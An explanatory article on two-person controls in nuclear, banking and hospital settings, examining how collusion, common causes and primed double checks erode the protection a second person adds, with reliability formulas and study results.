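# Collusion and correlated compromise in two-person controls

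## What is a two-person control, and what does it assume?

A two-person control is a rule that at least two authorised people must take part in or approve an act. Armed forces, banks, hospitals and custodians of digital money apply such rules to dangerous or valuable acts so that no one can do serious damage alone. For example, to launch the Titan II, an American nuclear missile of the Cold War, two officers had to turn two keys at the same time. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, cites Eric Schlosser's history of the missile for the detail that the switches were too far apart for one person to work both. An officer who overpowered his partner and took the second key would therefore still have been unable to launch the missile alone.

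Banks use a similar rule for large payments. One clerk enters the payment, and no money moves until a second clerk releases it. The missile officers and the bank clerks are all *controllers*, people whose participation or approval the rule requires.

### Five names for related rules

Different trades have their own names for these arrangements, and practitioners use the names loosely. The arrangements differ mainly in what they divide between people.

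A *two-person rule* in the strict sense puts two qualified people in the same place at the same time to watch each other, without dividing the work between them. Nuclear sites rely on it heavily. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the usual conditions in *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020), a guide for governments and plant operators. Both people need a clear view of each other and of the nuclear material, and enough training to recognise a wrong move.

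*Separation of duties* splits a process so that no one person can both carry out and conceal a wrongful transaction. The people involved may never meet. If the storekeeper who holds the goods does not also keep the stock records, a theft leaves a mismatch between the stock and the records that someone else can find. The standard reference for companies is COSO's *Internal Control* (2013), a framework from a committee sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations. COSO treats separation as a normal part of control design and expects managers to find a substitute where it is impractical, as in a firm with one bookkeeper.

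*Dual control* divides the means of access between two people, so that each holds one key or combination and neither person can gain access alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) permits one such arrangement for missile maintenance, in which a door at the launch site has two combination locks. The person watching the door has one combination, the maintenance team has the other, and no individual may know both.

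Under the *four-eyes principle*, a term common in banking, one person's decision takes effect only after another person has reviewed it. The review can come hours later and in a different building. The bank payment is an example of both the four-eyes principle and simple separation of duties, so the terms overlap.

A *threshold rule*, or k-of-n rule, lets any k out of n controllers authorise an act. The Titan II launch was 2-of-2. A company that stores cryptocurrency might give signing keys to five directors and require any three of them to approve a transfer, which is a 3-of-5 rule.

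These arrangements all require a second person, but they differ in what that person sees, and so in their chance of noticing that something is wrong. A partner under a two-person rule watches the act. A reviewer under the four-eyes principle may see only a form that the first person filled in. The holder of the second combination may know only that a colleague wants the door open.

### Error and the lone wrongdoer

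Two-person controls guard against honest mistakes, such as a technician connecting the wrong cable or a clerk typing an extra zero, and against deliberate acts by one person, such as theft or sabotage. Auditors distinguish the two by intention. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), uses this distinction and applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

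The US Air Force's two-person concept covers both dangers. It is meant to "minimize and detect opportunities for a lone individual" to carry out "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), which the current instruction replaced, had the stronger aim of making sure that a lone individual "cannot" do these things. Both versions concern a lone individual, so neither covers two crew members who have agreed on an unauthorised procedure.

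The second person needs to know what the correct step looks like to catch a mistake. Catching a saboteur also requires them to keep watching a colleague who may be trying to hide something, and then to act. The U.S. Air Force sets requirements for both. Each team member must be certified under a personnel reliability programme, which screens people for nuclear duties, and must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step promptly. Team members must stop such a step at once and report it. They must also report a violation if a lone individual had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nobody touched anything.

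A control that works well against mistakes may still work badly against fraud, because people who commit fraud try to hide it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, states in *AS 2401* that audit procedures that are effective for detecting error may be ineffective for detecting fraud. The same caution applies to a second signature. A releasing clerk who compares the amount on the screen with the amount on the invoice will catch an extra zero but will pass a well-made false invoice.

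### The independence assumption

The case for a second person rests on a short calculation. Suppose each of two controllers fails once in 100 times. "Fails" can mean missing a mistake or going along with a theft, depending on the danger in question. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

One extra person has made failure a hundred times rarer.

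This calculation depends on the *independence assumption*, which is that one controller's failure does not make the other's more likely. Here, the second controller's chance of failing is 1 in 100 whether or not the first has failed. If the two controllers always fail on the same occasions, both fail once in 100 times and the second person adds no protection. Most real pairs presumably fall between these extremes, and the more strongly their failures are linked, the less protection the second person adds.

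The same arithmetic explains why organisations use threshold rules. Under a 2-of-2 rule, one sick controller stops all business. If each is unavailable one day in 100, the rule blocks legitimate acts on about two days in 100. Under a 2-of-3 rule, business stops only when at least two of the three are away, which happens on about three days in 10,000. The barrier is weaker, though. Any two bad controllers are now enough, and three different pairs could form, so the chance that at least two fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that enough controllers fail drops to about 1 in 100,000. That figure comes from multiplying three small probabilities instead of two, so it depends even more on the assumption that the failures are independent.

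Some of the more detailed Air Force rules seem intended to keep the assumption true. For instance, two people with only interim certification may not form a team, so at least one member has passed the full process. A person controlling entry to a restricted zone may not form a team with someone already inside it. A visitor who does not qualify as a team member needs two escorts who do.

### How two people fail together

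The simplest way for a two-person control to fail is *collusion*, a knowing agreement between controllers, or between a controller and an outsider, to defeat the control. For example, the clerk who enters payments and the clerk who releases them might agree to pay a company they secretly own and split the money. The payment record may look normal afterwards, because two authorised people took part, as the rule required.

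A single cause can also make both controllers fail, even if neither knows about the other. This is called *correlated compromise*. A criminal might bribe each clerk separately, threaten both, or send both the same forged instruction from the chief executive. A software fault that shows both clerks the wrong account number has the same effect. According to the IAEA, outsiders may recruit or blackmail people with authorised access, whom it calls insiders, or exploit them without their knowledge, for example through a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. Computer networks widen the reach of a single cause. The IAEA notes that an insider with privileged access might remotely compromise assets in different places at the same time, so separating assets physically does not guarantee independence.

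Authority can be a common cause too. The PCAOB observes that managers can direct employees to commit fraud or can solicit their help. If both clerks report to the manager who gives the order, it reaches both of them, and each may assume the other has already questioned it.

A two-person control can also fail without any ill will. A clerk who has released several thousand payments, all of them correct, may approve the next one without reading it. The log then shows two names even though only one person made a decision. According to IAEA guidance, the two-person rule works only while the partners do not become complacent, for example through long friendship. The IAEA therefore advises managers to rotate the members of each pair whenever they can. Rotation probably also helps against collusion, since partners who change often have less time to learn whether the other would take part.

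Distinguishing these cases matters because their remedies differ. Stricter vetting may keep out a dishonest clerk, but neither vetting nor rotation helps when a faulty screen misleads two honest clerks.

### Collusion in the rule-makers' own texts

The bodies that write control standards acknowledge this limit. COSO's list of limitations includes the ability of managers, other staff and third parties "to circumvent controls through collusion". It also includes faulty judgement, simple errors and managers' power to override controls. Because of these limitations, COSO promises only "reasonable but not absolute assurance" that an organisation will meet its objectives.

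American auditors work from a similar statement in the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal control over its financial reporting. It lists both collusion and improper override by managers as ways around the controls. The PCAOB describes such limitations as known features of the financial reporting process and says companies can design safeguards that "reduce, though not eliminate, this risk".

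The two fraud standards add that collusion also spoils the evidence an auditor would use to detect it. An auditor has more confidence in a figure when the ledger, a manager's explanation and a supplier's letter all agree. That confidence again assumes independence, meaning that the sources would not all be wrong in the same way. Colluders can make these sources agree. In the PCAOB's examples, several employees give the same misleading explanation, or a third party working with management sends a false confirmation. Colluders may also present false evidence that the controls have been working. The IAASB warns that collusion may lead an auditor to find evidence persuasive "when it is, in fact, false", and lists the degree of collusion among the factors that affect whether an auditor detects a fraud. A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence against collusion than against a thief working alone.

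Nuclear security guidance covers multiple insiders more fully, but its basic measures assume a single insider acting alone. The IAEA wants operators to divide up areas, duties, working hours and information so that one person will probably lack something needed to complete a theft or sabotage. It defines collusion to include cooperation with another insider or with an outsider, and tells operators to test their defences against both kinds where appropriate. It also advises them to plan incident responses on the assumption that one of the responders could be an adversary.

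Lyman (2013), in *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*, grants that a two-person rule cannot give complete protection against a conspiracy, but argues that it complicates a plot even for a small group of insiders. He was criticising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Its staff had proposed an explicit two-person rule for handling sensitive nuclear material, at an estimated cost of $165,000 for the three most sensitive facilities and about $550,000 for eight others. The commissioners insisted on a cost-benefit analysis, and in 2013 the staff postponed the proposal. Lyman thought the demand misguided because nobody can sensibly put a dollar value on preventing the theft of enough material for a bomb. The Department of Energy had by then used a two-person rule at its own facilities for decades.

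Testing a site against collusion is harder than testing it against one insider, largely because there are so many possible combinations of people. A plant with 200 insiders has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million possible groups of three, and the members of each group bring different access, authority and knowledge. The IAEA acknowledges that developing enough scenarios is challenging, and suggests that operators instead evaluate the measures that help to prevent collusion, such as compartmentalisation and surveillance. It recommends largely the same measures against an insider acting alone.

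## How much protection is left when two people's failures are linked?

Statisticians and reliability engineers have several ways to calculate how much protection a second person adds when failures are partly linked. By all of these methods, even a weak link between the two people's failures removes most of the benefit.

### Formulas for linked failure

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two events go together. It is 0 if two people's failures are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same occasions. For two people with the same failure rate p, the chance that both fail is

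p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the risk if the two failures were independent, and the second is the extra risk from the link. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 11 in 10,000. That is about eleven times the independent risk, although most people would call a correlation of 0.1 weak. Even a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the independent risk.

If the first person fails, the chance that the second also fails is p + r(1 − p), which is the formula divided by p. In the example this is about 11%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. The second person still stops nearly nine failures in ten, so the control is worth having, but it makes failure about nine times rarer rather than a hundred.

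The link also reduces the benefit of more reliable staff. Suppose training cuts each person's failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If their failures were independent, joint failure would become a hundred times rarer. With r still at 0.1, it falls only from about 11 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

Engineers met the same problem with backup pumps and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that a shared cause can undo the effect of redundancy, and they credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures since the 1970s. A standard tool is the *beta-factor model*. It assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to a shared cause that disables every component at once, and treats the rest as independent. The chance that two components both fail is then approximately

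βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, again about 11 in 10,000. Adding a third person shrinks the second term to less than one in a million, but the first stays at 1 in 1,000, so the total risk barely changes. In this model, no number of extra controllers can bring the risk below βp.

Assuming that a shared cause makes all three controllers fail is realistic if they all read the same faulty screen, but too pessimistic if the cause is a threat that one of them might resist. Engineers have more detailed models for such cases, including the multiple beta-factor model on Rausand and Lundteigen's list, which allows for causes that affect only some components.

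### Dependence between a worker and a checker

Nuclear safety analysts apply similar arithmetic to people. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is a method for estimating how often operators' mistakes will cause a system to fail. In a draft of its handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) consider one person who performs a task and another who checks it. Squaring one person's error rate would give the chance that both err if the two were equally accurate and fully independent, a situation Swain and Guttmann call "most unusual". They think complete dependence is also unusual, though less so, and define three levels in between.

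*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas from the final handbook. Here p is the second person's failure rate without any link, and the last two columns assume a rate of 0.01 for each person.

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | With p = 0.01 | Both fail, per 10,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
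| Zero | p | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

When the two failure rates are equal, these levels are correlations of 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. Even "low" dependence makes joint failure six times as common as it would be if the failures were independent.

The analyst has to judge which level applies. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when two tasks are close together in space and time, or when the two people are similar in status, training and responsibility, and choosing the higher level when in doubt between two. They illustrate the levels with a tax return. If someone adds a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction, dependence is high because the second attempt repeats the same calculation. Adding the column in the other direction makes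 dependence low, but not zero, since a badly written 3 that looked like an 8 the first time will probably look like an 8 again. An accountant who works from the client's own records depends on them completely, so a believable false expense goes undetected. The same applies to a clerk who releases payments based on a colleague's paperwork.

The numbers assigned to the levels are also judgements. Swain and Guttmann tried setting the levels at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way to certain failure, but thought the jump from zero to low dependence was much too large. They settled on about 5%, 15% and 50% because the results seemed realistic, and called the values interim. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

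Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the link from data, using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from 20% to 100% of the way to certain failure. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures, and the list leaves out pairs that never failed together, so the true links may well be weaker. The same student also performed both actions in a pair. The THERP table is therefore a better guide to how quickly protection disappears as the link strengthens than to the failure rate of any given pair of people.

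### Separate decisions with a shared cause

A shared briber can strongly link two people's decisions even when they decide separately. Suppose a criminal offers bribes to both of a bank's payment clerks on 1% of occasions. Each clerk decides alone, does not know about the other's offer, and accepts with probability 0.1. On the other 99% of occasions, each clerk fails through ordinary error with probability 0.0001.

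Each clerk's average failure rate is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011.

An auditor who knew only this average, and assumed independence, would square it and expect about 1.2 joint failures in a million occasions. The actual rate is

0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000, which is some 83 times higher. The clerks' failures are linked because one clerk's failure is strong evidence that the criminal is active that day. If the first clerk has failed, there is a 91% chance that both have received offers, and so about a 9% chance that the second has failed too.

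The whole difference comes from timing. If the criminal approached each clerk as often as before but on unrelated days, each clerk's average failure rate would stay the same and the joint failure rate would fall back to 1.2 in a million.

The general rule behind this example comes from software engineering. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. The hope is that different teams will make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when that hope is justified. For each possible input, they consider the proportion of programmers whose program would get it wrong. This proportion can be thought of as the input's difficulty, d. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability d². Averaged over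 all inputs, the chance of joint failure is

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it equals the amount by which assuming independence underestimates the risk. The two programs fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally hard.

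In the example of the two clerks, each day takes the place of an input. The difficulty is 0.1 on days with bribes and 0.0001 on other days. The square of the average difficulty contributes about 0.000001 to the joint failure rate and the variance contributes about 0.000099, so nearly all of the risk of joint failure comes from the variance.

In this model, two people from the same population can never do better than independence, because a variance cannot be negative. Two people from different populations might, because a covariance replaces the variance, and it is negative if the occasions that are hard for one person tend to be easy for the other. For example, an engineer and an accountant may miss different things in the same invoice. This is a reason to choose controllers with different training and different managers, though these differences do little good if the same bribe would tempt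 both.

### A test with 27 programs

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

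The individual program versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

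The students had made some of the same mistakes without any contact. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Several overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

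The strength of the link also varied widely between pairs. One version from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine, in California, failed on all 323 of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. But most pairs with one program from each university never failed together. Eckhardt and Lee had doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe such a pattern, and these results support them.

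Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one small program and may not extend to others. They conclude that extra versions may protect less than a calculation assuming independent failures suggests, not that they are useless. Interest in the method has revived because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

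### An adversary who chooses

The programs in that experiment received random inputs. An adversary can search for inputs on which all of them fail, so a deliberate attack is worse than random failures with the same average correlation.

An adversary can choose when to act. In the example of the two clerks, the joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 includes the 99% of occasions on which nobody offers a bribe. Once the criminal has approached both clerks, the chance that both accept is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. A bank can use the lower figure to estimate its losses over many ordinary payments, but the higher one applies to a single very large payment that a criminal has chosen in advance. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the joint failure rate over random occasions is the average of d², while a well-informed adversary aims for its maximum.

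The adversary may also be able to choose whom to approach. Suppose any two of ten clerks can release a payment. Two are deep in debt and would each accept a bribe with probability 0.5, while the other eight would each accept with probability 0.01. A criminal who approaches two clerks at random succeeds about 0.7% of the time. One who knows about the debts and approaches those two succeeds 25% of the time, even though the average honesty of the staff is the same.

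Unlike faulty valves, adversaries can also change their method after a failure. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes this point about nuclear sites. Security has to withstand intelligent people who may think of an attack the designers did not, and it relies on guards who may grow complacent because attacks almost never happen.

### Two of two, or two of many

A larger pool of controllers gives the adversary more candidates. Both people must accept the adversary's offer under a 2-of-2 rule, but under a 2-of-n rule the adversary can approach all n and needs only two to accept. If each accepts independently with probability 0.1, the adversary's chance of success is 1% when n is 2, about 8% when n is 5, and about 26% when n is 10.

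| Rule | Possible pairs | Chance that at least two accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 1% |
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 3% |
| 2-of-5 | 10 | 8% |
| 2-of-10 | 45 | 26% |
| 2-of-20 | 190 | 61% |

These figures leave out the chance that somebody reports the offer, which grows with each manager approached. Still, a rule that lets any two of 20 managers approve a payment is much weaker than one that names two particular managers, even though both require two signatures.

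Raising the threshold along with the size of the pool restores the protection. A 3-of-5 rule fails 0.9% of the time under the same assumptions, slightly less often than 2-of-2, and it still works when two people are away.

Protection also depends on who selects the pair. Suppose a bank has 20 clerks and draws two at random each day to release payments. A criminal who has bribed two of them must wait, on average, 190 days for both to be on duty together. If any two clerks could volunteer at any time, the criminal would not have to wait. Random selection therefore lets an organisation keep a large staff without giving an adversary the full benefit of having more people to corrupt, provided that clerks cannot swap shifts or predict the draw.

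### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire for three reasons. Extra guards can introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats the whole force, such as an infiltrator among the new recruits. Guards may also shirk because they expect colleagues to stay alert. And an organisation that feels safer may overcompensate by taking more risks. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* recounts Sagan's comparison with an aircraft, where more engines make it less likely that all will stop but more likely that one will explode and bring down the plane.

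Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which Bunn describes in his reply. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each, which gives an 84% chance that at least one does the job, the highest for any number of guards. That chance falls to 56% with five guards and to zero with six.

Bunn agreed that guards affect each other's performance and added other reasons for concern, such as overtime and rushed background checks. But he noted that there was no public data on how strong these effects are, and that the results depend heavily on the assumptions. If each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, instead of subtracting a fixed amount, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, effectiveness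 climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards. Bunn thought a multiplier more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not find that a sixth guard makes the whole force ineffective.

He also argued that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a stronger force might stay and fight. One traitor is a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers but should make little difference among 20. A small force may also not have enough people for a two-person rule, while a larger one can require two or more people wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

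The two arguments are compatible. Sagan's applies when one bad guard is enough for an attack, so every recruit adds a possible point of failure. Bunn's larger force is safer because it can raise the number of bad guards an attack requires. Suppose one recruit in 1,000 is an infiltrator. Without a two-person rule, one infiltrator is enough, and the chance of having at least one is 0.5% in a force of five and 2% in a force of 20. If the larger force adopts a two-person rule, an attack from within needs two infiltrators, and the chance of having at least two is only 0.02%.

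That last figure again holds only if the two failures are independent. A hostile group that places one member in the guard force may well try to place another, and hurried vetting could let both through.

Later work has not settled how strong Sagan's effects are in practice. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system as it gained guards and found support for two of the three hypotheses. Common-mode error could make the system less secure, and shirking made that effect worse. Because the simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are coherent, but not that real guards behave this way. Bunn had suggested a more direct test. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with laser weapons, and researchers could compare how guard forces of different sizes perform in them. He acknowledged that guards who know an exercise is under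 way are less likely to shirk.

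## Why does a second checker often fail to check?

Two honest people can fail together because the second does not really check. Hospitals are the best place to measure this because many require two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it, and researchers can compare what the nurses gave with what the doctor ordered.

A second nurse's check is *independent* if the nurse works out an answer from the doctor's order without knowing the first nurse's answer, and *primed* if the nurse has already seen or heard that answer. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), in *Independent Double Checks* (2019), gives an example of priming in which a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is 5 units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, add that a good check is "cognitively active",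 meaning that the second nurse thinks about the dose instead of just going through the steps. They warn that a completed form doesn't prove that a check was independent or cognitively active.

### What observers saw on children's wards

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent trained observers to nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks, the observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They recorded each drug and dose and how the nurses checked it, but could not see the patients' medication charts. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the charts to find errors.

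Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. It described the procedure in detail and told nurses not to give each other information about the medicine beforehand, but they nearly always shared it.

| How nurses checked the dose | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 | 6.5% |

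An auditor who only asked whether a second nurse took part would have found more than 93% compliance. But the double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. Errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm affected about 11% of the double-checked doses and 13% of the others.

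After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that double-checking lowered the odds of an error by 11%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit or none. They could not tell whether independent checks work, because they saw only 43 in the study.

Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, which included vitamins and skin creams. They double-checked 416, and those had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. The adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower, which was statistically significant, even though all but seven of these checks were primed. A primed check may therefore be useful when a nurse has a reason to ask for one. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, perhaps because they were less sure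 of their calculations. But because nurses chose which doses to check, part of the difference may come from the doses themselves.

Earlier research was no more conclusive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found insufficient evidence that double-checking prevents more errors than single-checking. Of the studies they rated as good, only two compared error rates, and only one of those found a significant benefit. Some of the other studies had serious flaws. In a trial with insulin injections, for instance, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked for the single-check group's errors in medical records. This difference probably made double-checking look more effective than it was.

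The problem does not seem to be unique to nursing. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of checking in aviation and the chemical industry that also found that a second person did not improve error detection.

### From two signatures to one decision

A procedure that requires two signatures can turn into a single decision without anyone meaning to break the rule. It might happen like this:

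1. A nurse reads the order, works out the dose and fills a syringe, but takes the medicine from the wrong vial.
2. The nurse needs a second signature and calls over a colleague, who is in the middle of another task.
3. The first nurse names the drug and the dose and holds up the syringe, so the colleague knows what answer to expect.
4. The colleague compares the syringe with what the first nurse has just said. Going back to the order and repeating the calculation would take several minutes more.
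5. The volume in the syringe matches the description, and the colleague signs.

The record shows two signatures, but only the first nurse has consulted the order. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) define a check as comparing information from two or more sources. By that definition, the colleague has hardly checked anything, because the syringe and the description of it both came from the first nurse. *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (Lean Blog, 2026) notes that in a similar case, whatever led the first nurse to the wrong vial was still there when the second arrived.

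According to Zhao and colleagues, some nurses in Dutch hospitals did the second check only afterwards, or skipped it when they judged the risk to be low. The first nurse's decision can also get worse if they take less care because a colleague will check the dose later.

Written policies often fail to rule this out. Halligan and colleagues obtained usable policies from 82 English hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. Of these, 52 required an independent double check, but only 21 explained how to do one or why independence matters. One medication safety officer told them that nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" Better wording alone may not be enough, since the Sydney hospital had a detailed policy and its nurses still primed each other.

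*Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a double check staff actually carry out. At a Swiss hospital that requires independent double checks for opioids, 86 pairs of staff prepared morphine for a mannequin in a room with planted errors. The assessors looked for seven elements of a proper double check, and the typical pair performed one. About half of the pairs double-checked the dose, 24% the patient's identity and 9% the route (whether the drug should be swallowed or injected). In 40% of the sessions, nobody noticed that the name on the patient's wristband differed from the one in the medical record.

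### Why the second person misses errors

People who have already heard an answer tend to look for signs that it is right, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. Confirmation bias may explain some of these misses, but a resuscitation is also hurried and stressful, and the study's figures do not separate the two causes.

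Two nurses can also make the same error even when the second cannot see the first one's answer. ISMP distinguishes errors that originate with one person, such as an arithmetic mistake, from errors with an outside cause, such as a badly designed label. A second nurse working alone will rarely make the same arithmetic mistake, but may well misread the same label.

People can also try less hard when a colleague is present, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, tested this in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each nurse gave medicines under single-checking and also in a pair under independent double-checking. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more planted errors when checking alone than when acting as the first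 of two checkers. Adding a second checker can therefore make the first catch fewer errors, much as Sagan feared that extra guards would make their colleagues less alert.

Rank is another obstacle. In a study of 19 nurses at a children's hospital in New Zealand, included in Zhao and colleagues' review, junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) reports something similar from a simulation. Some first nurses suspected a problem, but the second nurse wrongly reassured them or hurried them along. The second nurse did harm in those pairs, because the first might have stopped if working alone.

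Time pressure affects some steps more than others. Observers at a British children's hospital watched 2,000 doses and found that nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but dose calculations only 30% of the time. Nurses apparently kept the quick comparisons and often skipped the step that takes the most thought. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% blamed interruptions for missed double checks and 83% blamed staff shortages and workload. At a Sydney hospital, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

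A checker who almost never finds anything wrong also has little reason to keep looking closely. One cancer centre in Singapore made double-checking optional after staff came to see it as a "ritualistic chant" and an attempt to restore independent checks had failed. Staff reported six to eight medication errors a year under the old rule and four a year under the new one. With so few known errors, a nurse might check doses for years without catching one. Such reports miss many errors, though, so the drop does not show that the change was safe. Judging by the Sydney figures, errors can also be common on a ward where nurses seldom notice them.

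### When a second checker does help

The 2026 simulation by Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on independent checks because the researchers required nurses to do them. Pairs caught 77.7% of the planted errors, compared with 66.3% for nurses checking alone, but only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from checking in pairs.

The results also allow a rough test of whether two nurses miss errors independently. If they did, a pair's miss rate would be the square of a single nurse's.

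| Nurses | One nurse alone missed | Both would miss, if independent | Pairs actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Experienced | 36.8% | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Early-career | 27.0% | 7.3% | 33.0% |

Overall, the pairs missed about twice as many errors as independence would predict, which is close to what Swain and Guttmann's formula gives for "high" dependence. Part of this excess may arise because some planted errors were harder to spot than others, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. That effect cannot explain the early-career result, because if two people each check as carefully as they would alone, the pair cannot miss more errors than either would alone. Either those nurses tried less hard in pairs, as the measure of social loafing suggests, or the difference between their single and paired results is due to chance. That difference was not statistically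 significant.

Douglass and colleagues found that nurses who double-checked a drug noticed a wrong vial more often than a wrong dose. In a simulated emergency with both errors planted, 43 pairs of nurses prepared either insulin, which hospital policy required them to double-check, or midazolam, a sedative with no such requirement. All of the double-checking pairs noticed that the vial was wrong, compared with 54% of the others. Only 33% noticed that the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of the others. Spotting the wrong dose means repeating a calculation, whereas a nurse can spot the wrong vial by reading two labels. The comparison is imperfect, since nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy says.

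Checkers also do better when they know exactly what to look for. In a 2010 simulation that ISMP describes, second nurses used a checklist to catch medicines meant for another patient. They caught 80% of these errors when the checklist included a step to verify the patient's identity and 15% when it did not.

The highest detection rates come from pharmacies. ISMP cites two studies, from 1998 and 2001, in which a second person found 95% of errors. At that rate, a second check would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Pharmacy staff may find it easier to work separately. A safety officer in the survey by Halligan and colleagues thought independent checking came naturally to pharmacy staff, while nurses did not always have the same routines.

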